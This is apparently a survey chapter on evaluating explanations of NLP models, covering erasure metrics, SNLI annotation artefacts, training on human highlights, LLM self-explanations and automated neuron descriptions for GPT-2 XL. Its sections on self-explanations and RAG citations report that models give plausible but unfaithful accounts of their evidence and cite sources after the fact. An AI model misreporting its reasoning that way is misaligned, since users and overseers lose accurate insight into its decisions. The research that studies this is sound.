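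Another test unmarks a growing random share of the highlighted words. If a review's highlight contains both "great" and "superb", unmarking one barely lowers sufficiency, but comprehensiveness falls quickly because the unmarked text now includes a word that supports the label. If the highlight is "sits" and "laying", unmarking one sharply lowers sufficiency, but comprehensiveness falls slowly because neither word alone shows the conflict. The table combines the results for RoBERTa.

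| Dataset | Share of text marked | Accuracy from highlights | Relation between marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 19.1% | Poor | Repeat each other |
| SST | 34.6% | Poor | Repeat each other |
| Film reviews | 11.3% | Good | Repeat each other |
| MultiRC | 22.9% | Good | Depend on each other |
| FEVER | 24.0% | Good | Unclear |
| e-SNLI | 25.2% | Mixed | Depend on each other |

The FEVER result is unclear because both of its scores fell quickly. Carton and colleagues take this as a sign of a concise highlight in their general rule, but as a sign of irrelevant words when they discuss FEVER.

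### Predicting SNLI labels without the premise

A person can give sound reasons for a label even when a model has a much easier way to find it. Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's hypotheses to fit each label, and they tended to use the same tricks, which left patterns called *annotation artefacts*. In the premise of one example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is vaguer ("at least three people"), the neutral one adds a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction adds "not" ("not taking money for any of her sticks").

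To measure their effect, the paper trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. The classifier predicted 67.0% of SNLI's labels correctly. Always choosing the most common label would be correct 34% of the time, according to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020). On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset, fastText was correct 53.9% and 52.3% of the time.

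The problem persists in newer models and data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses was right 72% of the time on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, so a language model can reproduce crowdworkers' habits. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that the strongest cues for contradiction are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The hypothesis-only model's average confidence was 0.84 for these cues, compared with 0.62 for neutral cues and 0.58 for entailment cues.

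Suppose a person explains the contradiction about the bamboo sticks by marking "selling" in the premise and "not taking money" in the hypothesis. Those words justify the label, but a hypothesis-only model can reach the same label from "not". The mark on "selling" can't describe what the model used, because the model never received that word. An accurate highlight of "not" would still get a token F1 of 0.40 against the human one. Neutral pairs are even less informative, because annotators marked words only in the hypothesis, so a model that never received the premise could match their highlights perfectly.

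Models trained on both sentences may still use the premise. The standard model in the e-SNLI experiments read both sentences and was right 84% of the time, so the premise must have helped with some pairs. But neither a correct label nor a human highlight can show whether it helped with a particular pair.

Camburu and colleagues hoped that written explanations would be harder than labels to produce from artefacts. They trained one network to predict labels and another to write explanations, both from the hypothesis alone, and checked the first 100 test pairs by hand. The networks got 66 labels and 6.83 explanations right, counting partial credit for the explanations.

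e-SNLI concludes that using artefacts to explain is about ten times harder than using them to label. Part of that gap exists because writing an explanation is harder than choosing one of three labels. A similar network that read both sentences got 49.8% of its explanations right, and a version with attention got 64.27%. Still, the drop from about 50% to 7% when the network reads only the hypothesis is large enough to support the paper's main point. The test covers written explanations rather than highlights, and a hypothesis-only model could find at least half of the words people highlighted in many examples.

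### Training on the marked words

If models don't already use the words that people mark, researchers can try to train them to. Zaidan and colleagues did this in 2007 with contrast examples, which are copies of a review with one marked passage removed. The classifier has to be less confident about the copy than about the original. In a classifier that adds up a weight for each word, the difference between the two scores is the total weight of the deleted words. The classifier can meet the requirement only by giving those words weight, so the training changes which words it uses.

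Many later methods train the model's attention weights or other importance scores to resemble human highlights. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compares two networks that classify a film review using a weighted sum of its sentences. One learned its weights only from the labels, while the other learned to give high weights to sentences that people had marked. Accuracy was 88.5% for the first and 90.0% for the second, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200.

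Crowdworkers then saw each network's three highest-weighted sentences for the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly. They preferred the sentences from the network trained on highlights for 72 reviews and those from the label-only network for 34, and judged the two equal for 60. For one positive review, the label-only network ranked a sentence about the limits of New York society first, while the network trained on highlights ranked "the performances are absolutely breathtaking" first.

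The workers judged how well the sentences supported the label, so this result is about plausibility. Strout and colleagues also noticed a possible drawback. When both networks misclassified a review, the one trained on highlights tended to show sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other showed more that supported the right one. They looked at too few cases to be sure, but if the pattern holds, Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about convincing explanations applies here.

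Training on highlights has also helped with NLI. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) trained a model's attention to favour the words in people's written explanations. Accuracy improved on the original dataset and on other NLI datasets, and the model gave more attention to the premise and less to punctuation. The shift in attention is weak evidence that the model used the premise more, or relied less on hypothesis-only shortcuts, because the training rewarded attention itself.

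In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that the training that best reproduces human highlights doesn't necessarily give the most accurate labels, partly because some highlights contain too little information. They raised accuracy on MultiRC by 3% with methods that account for this.

### Using the marked words or only displaying them

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this kind of training makes a model rely on the marked words. The training minimises a combined loss:

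total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss measures how far an attribution method's scores are from the human highlight, and λ sets the weight of this loss. A model can reduce the loss by relying more on the marked words, or by changing only the part of its computation that the attribution method measures.

To tell these apart, Ferreira and colleagues trained with one attribution method and checked the result with others. They trained on SST and tested on other review collections. For training, they used attention in the last layer, *attention rollout* (which combines the attention weights of all layers) or gradient times input. The methods they used only for checking included DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the whole network. In the table, "joint" training minimises the combined loss, and "strict" training forces the explanation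 loss close to its lowest possible value. Agreement with human highlights is an AUC score on SST, where a random order gets 50.

| Training | Agreement of the trained method (before training on highlights) | Agreement of DecompX | F1, film reviews | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 (35.6) | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 28.7 (27.9) | 57.4 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
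| Attention, strict | 87.6 (35.6) | 56.8 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, strict | 89.1 (27.9) | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Gradient times input, strict | 81.5 (50.7) | 64.8 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Training the last layer's attention more than doubled its agreement with people's highlights, but the agreement of DecompX's attributions hardly changed. The model had learned to match the highlights in its last layer, while the lower layers worked much as before. Its attention weights alone would have suggested that it now reasoned more like a person.

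Strict training with rollout changed the scores of every method that Ferreira and colleagues checked, which suggests the model relied more on the marked words. The model also did worse on every review collection. This fits the erasure tests, where RoBERTa was less accurate with SST's highlights alone than with the full snippets, because a model that relies too heavily on those highlights loses useful evidence.

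Joint training with rollout raised F1 on the film reviews but barely changed the agreement scores, so greater reliance on the marked words is unlikely to explain the gain. Results also varied a lot between the 15 runs of each kind, and the averages rose mainly because fewer runs went badly. The study covers only sentiment, one pretrained model and highlights derived from phrase ratings, so results could differ on other tasks.

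Kamp and colleagues tested more tasks and models in 2025. They trained the last-layer attention of BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, to match the highlights in 14 versions of six datasets. Average F1 rose on only six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model. On e-SNLI, it stayed the same or fell by up to 2%.

BERT showed the clearest gain in transfer on AURC-8, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. When the test topics differed from the training topics, its F1 rose by 14%, from 0.692 to about 0.79. On familiar topics it rose by only 1%, and on new topics the other three models got worse. ModernBERT gained 22% on one version of HateXplain, but it started at 0.499 and finished below ordinary BERT's 0.660.

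Kamp and colleagues expected the most sufficient highlights to help most. They measured sufficiency with a score like ERASER's, in which lower is better, but calculated it for the gold label. Across whole datasets, they found no reliable relation between sufficiency and improvement. For single texts, predictions tended to be more accurate when sufficiency was poor. They take this as a sign of how the unmarked words interact with the highlight.

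Part of that result follows from the formula. If the gold label's probability is more than 0.50 higher for the full text than for the highlight, the full-text probability must be above 0.50, so the prediction is correct. If it is more than 0.50 lower, the full-text probability must be below 0.50, and with two labels the prediction is wrong. The pattern at these extremes would therefore appear even if highlights had no effect on learning.

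On HateXplain, highlights containing every word that any annotator marked had better sufficiency for all four models than highlights containing only the words that all annotators marked. Training on the larger highlights also mostly helped more. Longer highlights usually have better sufficiency anyway, but the gains in training suggest that the words only some annotators marked also contained useful information.

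Kamp and colleagues measured sufficiency again after the training on highlights. The scores moved further from zero or became more variable. They should have moved towards zero if BERT and Pythia had learned to base their predictions on the marked words, because those words alone would then have given nearly the same probabilities as the full text.

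## Asking a language model to highlight its own evidence

The quickest way to get a highlight from a chat model is to ask for one. The user asks for a label, then asks which words in the text supported it, and a program marks those words in the text. The result is an *extractive self-explanation*. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A short review mentions hints that a film could be a blast, then adds "Alas, these are only hints." The model labelled the review "negative". When asked which phrase had most influenced its assessment, it returned the second sentence.

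### A second output

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. When Llama 3 generated "negative", its input was the review and the first question. When it generated the phrase, its input also included its own answer and a new question. The phrase therefore came from a separate computation, and nothing ensured that it reflected the computation behind the answer. Another model given the same conversation could have generated the same phrase, even though it had not produced the answer.

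Suppose a model labels the Seagal review "negative" because of the actor's name. When asked for its evidence, it will probably list "horrendous" instead, because its training text contains many examples of people giving reasons for disliking a film. The model is then in much the same position as an e-SNLI worker, who had to justify a label that someone else had chosen.

The list can still be accurate. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. The same learned values produce the label and the list, so the model may be able to simulate its own classification. Or the model may imitate people well enough, both when it labels a text and when it explains the label, that the two agree without any such simulation. In the second case, the list would be right when the model decides as a person would, and wrong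 when it relies on something a person wouldn't, such as an actor's name, which is when a user most needs the explanation.

### How the request changes the list

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from SST and explain its labels, and compared giving the explanation first with giving the label first. For the explanation, ChatGPT either scored every word from −1 to 1 or listed only the most significant words, about a fifth of the sentence.

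| What ChatGPT wrote | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then the label | 85% |
| Label, then a short list of words | 83% |
| A short list of words, then the label | 80% |

Putting the list first resembles the select-then-predict design but lacks its guarantee, because the whole sentence is still in the prompt and the label can depend on words outside the list. When the label comes first, the list can't have influenced it. Accuracy was still below 92%, presumably because the model reads the instruction to explain before it writes anything. With 100 sentences, each gap is only a few answers, so the exact sizes mean little. But Huang and colleagues are right to warn that a different prompt in effect creates a different model, and that an explanation applies only to the label given under the same prompt. Randl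 and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the explanation in a later message.

The wording of the instructions also matters. For the short list, ChatGPT was instructed to give the most significant words, ranked from most to least positive. A model can do this from its knowledge of English, without any information about what affected its label.

Requiring a fixed number of words can also distort the list. If the number is three, the model has to add two words when the label depends on only one, and leave out four when it depends on seven. Leaving words out makes the highlight look less comprehensive, however well the model can report on itself. Randl and colleagues asked for as many phrases as people had marked in the same text. This makes the comparison with people simpler, but it gives the model part of the human answer, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

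Numerical scores don't solve the problem, because ChatGPT used very few different values. Sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 distinct scores per sentence when the explanation came first and 5.69 when the label came first. Many words therefore tied, so Huang and colleagues chose at random which of them to remove first.

Finally, the program has to find the listed words in the text. A model may write "horrible" where the review has "horrendous", or join two phrases that are far apart, so there is no exact match. An exact copy can also be ambiguous. If a model lists "great" and the review contains it twice, Randl and colleagues' program marks the first occurrence, while Madsen and colleagues describe replacing the matching words in the paragraph, which would presumably remove both. In the earlier example of a review with two occurrences of "great", removing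 only the first gives a comprehensiveness of 0.02, and removing both gives 0.40.

Madsen and colleagues also tried a format that needs no matching, in which the model itself rewrites the paragraph and replaces the important words with "[redacted]". For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the results were nearly identical to those for lists, so matching errors were probably not the main reason its lists failed.

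### Tests on models from 2023 and 2024

Huang and colleagues scored ChatGPT's explanations for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They couldn't access its probabilities, so they used the numerical confidence it wrote beside each label. When ChatGPT gave the label before the explanation, its self-explanations scored 0.27 for comprehensiveness and 0.22 for sufficiency, compared with 0.27 and 0.20 for LIME. LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies of each sentence and about 20 minutes, while ChatGPT produced its explanation along with the answer.

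This is weaker support for self-explanations than it seems. The methods scored about the same but often disagreed about which words were important, and Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may be unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. In one test, they checked whether deleting words with higher scores caused larger changes in the confidence ChatGPT wrote. The correlations were close to zero for every method, including leave-one-out. The confidence hardly changed when a single word was deleted, so the test could not show that any method was better.

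Madsen and colleagues designed a check that needs only the model's answers. They asked the model to list the words it needed to determine the label, redacted those words, and asked it to classify the text again in a new session, with "unknown" as a possible answer. The list counted as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text. The new session matters because the model might otherwise change its answer just to agree with its earlier explanation.

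Madsen and colleagues tested five Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four datasets, using only texts that the models had labelled correctly. The largest Llama 2 model's lists of important words were faithful only on RTE, a collection of NLI pairs, and bAbI-1, a set of very simple stories about where people are. A bAbI-1 question depends on two words, a person and a place. On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral model was by far the best at listing the important words, while the larger Falcon model did better when it redacted the text itself. They conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general, because faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the format.

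A model that lists every word will always pass the check, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. A model might also answer "unknown" because the text is visibly incomplete, even if the remaining words would have been enough. A failed check is inconclusive too, because another prompt might have produced a better list. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) still relies mainly on this check to study whether training can make self-explanations more faithful.

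Randl and colleagues compared self-explanations with human highlights, gradients and attention. Three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters classified 200 food recall notices by hazard and 200 film review excerpts by sentiment. The self-explanations often resembled the human highlights but didn't fully follow the models' decisions. The food results need some caution because the models' F1 scores on that task were only 0.30 to 0.36, so many explanations justified wrong answers. The later journal version, *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), covers models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and reports the same gap between plausible explanations and the models' reasoning.

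### Brandl and Eberle's comparison

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) studied sentiment and the detection of forced labour. The current version (2026), retitled *A systematic comparison between extractive self-explanations and human rationales in text classification*, also covers claims about the climate. Four open-weight models chose a label and then listed up to a set number of words as evidence. Brandl and Eberle compared these lists with human highlights, gradient-based attribution and a random baseline.

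The sentiment texts are sentences from SST. The forced-labour texts come from RaFoLa, a collection of news articles in which people had marked signs of forced labour. Climate-Fever pairs claims about the climate with evidence from Wikipedia, and Brandl and Eberle collected human highlights for it themselves.

The models' agreement with people depended strongly on the length of the text and the difficulty of the task, which favours the sentiment sentences over the other two tasks. A short sentence has few words to choose from, and one or two usually express the opinion. A news article may describe the same abuse in several paragraphs, so a person and a model can mark different passages that are equally good evidence.

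People also disagreed with each other on Climate-Fever, where the annotators' kappa was 0.36, compared with 0.618 to 0.854 for the datasets in ERASER. When checking a claim about sea levels, one person might mark only the figure in the evidence, while another marks the whole clause that explains it. When human highlights vary this much, a model's low agreement with them is weak evidence that its highlight is bad.

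The erasure tests covered only sentiment and forced labour. Brandl and Eberle compared the explanations with a random order of words and with a "max" order, which ranks words greedily by how far the model's probability drops. The greedy order shows roughly how much the explanations could improve, but it has an unfair advantage because it uses the model's outputs on altered text, including any odd outputs on fragments.

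The models' lists consisted mostly of content words, which were sufficient to support the predictions. Attribution gave more weight to structural and formatting tokens. A chat model's template surrounds the review with line breaks, punctuation and markers, such as one that opens the user's turn. High scores on these tokens may be correct, even though they seem useless to a reader. Information about a sentence can collect at a token with no meaning of its own, such as the full stop in Eshuijs and colleagues' example, and the model may read it from there.

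The list gives words that are enough for the model to reach the same label, while attribution estimates how strongly the output responds to each token in the full prompt. Leaving out the template tokens would make attribution look more like human highlights, but it would also hide part of what the method measured.

### Whether a sufficient list shows what the model used

As in the Seagal review earlier, a word can be enough to support a label that doesn't depend on it. This happens easily with language models because they can classify almost any strong sentiment word without context. If a model relies on Seagal's name but lists "horrendous" as its evidence, the list will pass a sufficiency test even though the word hardly affected the original answer.

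Brandl and Eberle's results therefore show that the models can pick out good evidence, but not that they used it. Madsen and colleagues' check would catch the error in this example, since the model could still classify the review without "horrendous". But it would also reject a list that named only one of two words the model had used, if either word alone was enough for the classification. A planted cue would show more clearly whether a model had used the words it named.

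### Asking for an edit

Researchers can also ask the model to edit the text so that its label changes. The edited text is a *counterfactual*, and the changed words serve as a highlight. For the review about hints, Llama 3 replaced the second sentence with "And indeed, these are more than just hints." Researchers then give the new text to the model without the earlier conversation and check whether the label has changed. According to *Mind the Gap*, counterfactuals can be plausible and valid, and they were on average 16 times faster to produce than explanations from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

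*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. It used ERASER's film reviews and e-SNLI, and measured faithfulness as the share of edits that changed the model's label. Larger models did much better. The correlation between size and faithfulness was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points. The rise can't continue at that rate for long, because six doublings already add 72 points, and both model families date from 2024. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about today's largest models.

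Kalyvas and colleagues compared the edits with human highlights by calculating the share of changed words that people had marked. If a model changes five words and people had marked three of them, the score is 0.60. This score also rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.78. They conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. That goes further than the test shows, because an edit can change the output without replacing the words that produced the first answer. For example, changing "horrendous" to "wonderful" might reverse a label that had depended on Seagal's name.

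Kalyvas and colleagues also varied the prompt. In one version, the model had to name the key evidence for its label before editing the text. Its edits were then smaller and matched human highlights better, but they changed the label less often. A user who judged the explanations by how reasonable they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones. Keeping the classification and the edit in one conversation gave the most faithful edits in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

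Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They found a trade-off between changing the label and keeping the edit small. Without further instruction, models tend to make such large changes that a different label is no surprise, which tells a user little about the original decision. The models also didn't try to predict how they would label the edited text, and telling them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

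Kalyvas and colleagues, by contrast, report that edits mostly stayed close to the original. The two findings are compatible, because an edit can stay close to the original without being as small as possible. Rewriting one paragraph of a long review leaves most of the text intact, even if changing a single word would have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the smallest edits.

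### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested explanations by their usefulness for predicting a model's behaviour. They took 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages. A second model, GPT-5-mini, saw the passage, the first question and the answer that the model under test had given, and predicted that model's answer to the second question. It then tried again with an explanation of the first answer. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

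gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

For some explanations, a fixed template turned an attribution method's result into a sentence, such as one saying that the model relied mainly on a particular passage. The models being tested wrote the others. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
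|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word, from attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence, from attribution | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words in it | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution result rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason the model wrote after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

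Single words were useless here, and adding words to the most important sentence made it less helpful. More fluent wording didn't help either. None of these explanations is a list of words chosen by the model itself, but the results suggest that even a correctly chosen word may tell a reader too little to predict what the model will do next.

Llama's reasoning, written before its answer, raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but it also raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. Most of its value therefore seems to come from information about the passage, not about Llama, so the large gain doesn't establish that the reasoning was faithful. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention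 such an office. GPT-5-mini could use this to predict that the model would decline to answer, without learning how the model worked.

### Citations added after an answer

A similar failure affects systems that answer questions from documents and cite their sources. Some write the answer first and then look for a supporting document, so the citation can't show where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term *post-rationalization* for answering from memory and then finding a document that agrees. For example, a model that can already name Berlin as the capital of Germany might cite a page that confirms it. The citation is correct because the page supports the answer, but it is unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer without the page.

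Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations. The model first generates an answer without citations and then one with them. The researchers took short cited phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents without adding any supporting facts, and asked the questions again. When the same phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

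These citations were evidently often based on matching words. They don't prove that the model answered from memory, because it could have taken the fact from a genuine source in the prompt and then also cited the altered document. The test covers only one model from 2024. But a user who checks a citation by looking for the quoted phrase would find it in every altered document.

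## OpenAI's neuron descriptions: from activations to text and back

When a language model lists its evidence, the list may not match what the model used. Marks that show where a neuron is active don't have this problem, because they are measurements. But a description of what the marked tokens have in common is uncertain. A mark on "Seagal" is equally consistent with a neuron that responds to surnames, to actors or to capital letters. More texts narrow down the possible descriptions, but a description also covers texts that nobody has run through the model.

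There are also far too many such neurons for people to describe by hand. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 of them, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to write and test the descriptions.

### Describe, simulate and compare

According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training text through the model and recorded how active every neuron was at every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 then received the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short description. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their lecture notes *Automated Interpretability*, instead say that there were 50,000 excerpts and that GPT-4 received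 the top 20. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), who reused the data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, give five, as Lee and colleagues do.

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 received simplified activations, with negative values set to 0 and positive ones converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If a neuron's highest activation is 5.0, for example, an activation of 4.0 becomes 8, 1.0 becomes 2 and 0.1 becomes 0. Each line of the prompt contained one token and its number. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces an example in which one of the texts says that Moses is told to "take this writing". GPT-4 described the neuron, which is in the fifth layer, as responding to citations.

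In the second step, GPT-4 acts as a *simulator*. It receives the description and some new excerpts, without any activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The third step compares these predictions with the neuron's real activations. A description scores well if a reader who knows nothing else about the neuron can use it to predict where the neuron will be active.

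### The simulation score

The *simulation score* is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p, with the tokens from all the excerpts pooled together:

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages of the two series. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

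Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to words for foot movements, and the test text is "They quickly danced and clapped."

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| They | 0 | 0 |
| quickly | 0 | 1 |
| danced | 8 | 7 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| clapped | 2 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 1.67 and 1.33, and the score is

r = 42.67 / √(51.33 × 39.33) = 0.95

The simulator missed the weak response to "clapped", but this lowers the score only slightly because it predicted the strong response, and strong activations affect the score most. If it had instead predicted 2 for "clapped" and 0 for everything else, the score would have been only 0.05.

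Multiplying every prediction by ten gives 0, 10, 70, 0, 0 and 0. The top and bottom of the fraction both become ten times larger, with the top now 426.7, so the score is still 0.95. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) proves that multiplying all predictions by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the score. This is appropriate because a description such as "words for movements of the feet" doesn't specify how strong the activations should be. However, a good score is therefore no evidence that the predicted strengths were right.

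The choice of test texts matters as much as the formula. Suppose a neuron is active at one token in 10,000. Ten random excerpts contain 640 tokens, so there is only about a 6% chance that the neuron is active anywhere in them. If all the real values are zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. Bills and colleagues therefore combined random excerpts with excerpts where the neuron is most active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which criticises the resulting scores, reports that there were five of each. The excerpts where the neuron is most active are far from typical of ordinary text, so the score mainly reflects how well a description fits the neuron's highest activations.

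Bills and colleagues also devised a test that involves the model's output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far its probabilities for the next token moved. For comparison, they fixed the neuron at its average activation:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

Each D is the average distance between the model's normal probabilities and those after the replacement. If the simulated activations move the probabilities by 0.002 and the fixed average moves them by 0.008, the score is 0.75. Of the study's measures, this one is most like an erasure test, because it depends on what the neuron does to the output. It also takes a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team found the correlation a reasonable substitute and mostly used that.

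Because GPT-4 both writes the descriptions and predicts activations from them, it could also produce descriptions that work for GPT-4 but mean little to people. The team tested for this and found that people also preferred the higher-scoring descriptions.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI published a description for every neuron, along with the test excerpts, the real activations and GPT-4's prediction for each token, so anyone can check a score without running either model. It also released activations for texts that trigger each neuron at several levels between its strongest and weakest.

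Most of the scores are low. Pichat and colleagues report an average of 0.15, and Chen reports an average of 0.160 for the published predictions on a sample of 400 neurons. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports a score of at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, or about 0.33% of the total. Huang, Geiger and colleagues count about 1,700, still less than 0.6%. The high-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI says most of them are not very interesting.

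Some neurons respond to a word only in certain contexts. One is active at "had" only when the text is about how things could have been different, and another at "together" only after "get". The team found many such neurons by comparing GPT-4's descriptions with a table of each token's average activation. The table gives "had" the same value in every sentence, so if it predicts a neuron's activity badly, the neuron may depend on the surrounding words.

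A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern, that the simulator misread a good description, or that the neuron has no short description. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Human descriptions help separate these causes. They scored better than GPT-4's, so GPT-4 had missed something. But Pichat and colleagues report that the human descriptions also scored low, so a better writer alone would not have solved the problem.

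Bills and colleagues also varied parts of the procedure. The table combines the results that OpenAI, Pichat and colleagues, and Atkinson and Feucht report.

| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Neurons in deeper layers | Lower |
| A larger model to describe | Much lower |
| A more capable describer | Slowly higher |
| More excerpts for the describer | Hardly any change |
| Excerpts with weaker activations for the describer | Lower |
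| Revising the description | Higher |
| Training the described model with a different activation function | Higher |

In the revision step, GPT-4 suggests possible counterexamples to its own description, then uses the neuron's activations on them to rewrite the description. For the neuron in the example above, it might suggest sentences about clapping and typing. If the neuron is active at "clapped" but not at "typed", GPT-4 could change "movements of the feet" to something that includes clapping. This resembles an experiment more than the original method does, because GPT-4 chooses the texts to prove the description wrong.

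The method worked less well on larger models. OpenAI suggests that this may be because later layers are harder to explain. The decline is discouraging because the method is meant for models much larger than GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is very small by today's standards.

The team then tried describing directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and predict its activations, adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations better matched the predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The comparison favours the directions because they were optimised to score well, but it still shows that combinations of neurons can have short descriptions when the individual neurons do not.

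### Highlighted words instead of numbers

A list with one token and one number per line is hard to read. Lee and colleagues point out that it also takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. They compared it with four other prompts:

- *Highlight* shows the ordinary text with square brackets around the highly active tokens.
- *Summary* shows the text without marks, followed by a list of the highly active tokens.
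- *Highlight Summary* has both the brackets and the list.
- *Activation Value + Highlight Summary* also gives the numbers for the listed tokens.

They tried each prompt with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4 as the describer. GPT-3.5 was always the simulator, because the simulation needed token probabilities, which OpenAI's service did not provide for GPT-4. Five of the researchers also rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

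| Prompt | Tokens per prompt | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 | Simulation score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 2,338 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight Summary | 1,032 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Activation Value + Highlight Summary | 1,360 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

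For GPT-3.5, every new prompt improved both the scores and the ratings. The version with the most information did worse than the plain list of words, so the weaker model seems to have had trouble with the extra numbers. For GPT-4, there was no significant difference overall. Some of the neurons had already scored well with GPT-4 and the original prompt, which gives that prompt a small advantage, but the prompts also performed similarly on randomly chosen neurons. With a capable describer, the main benefit of highlighting was therefore a prompt less than half as long.

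Each prompt format can fail in its own way, which average scores don't show. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows GPT-4's descriptions of a neuron that responds to the token "amy" at the end of words. GPT-4 correctly wrote "words ending in 'amy'" when given the original list, but "adjectives related to texture" when given only brackets, presumably because words like "creamy" and "foamy" fit both descriptions. Adding the list of tokens corrected the mistake. Summary did worst on another neuron, which GPT-4 described as responding to conversational phrases or idioms. That description was rated 2.6, while the prompt with brackets, list and values led to "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement", which was rated 4.8.

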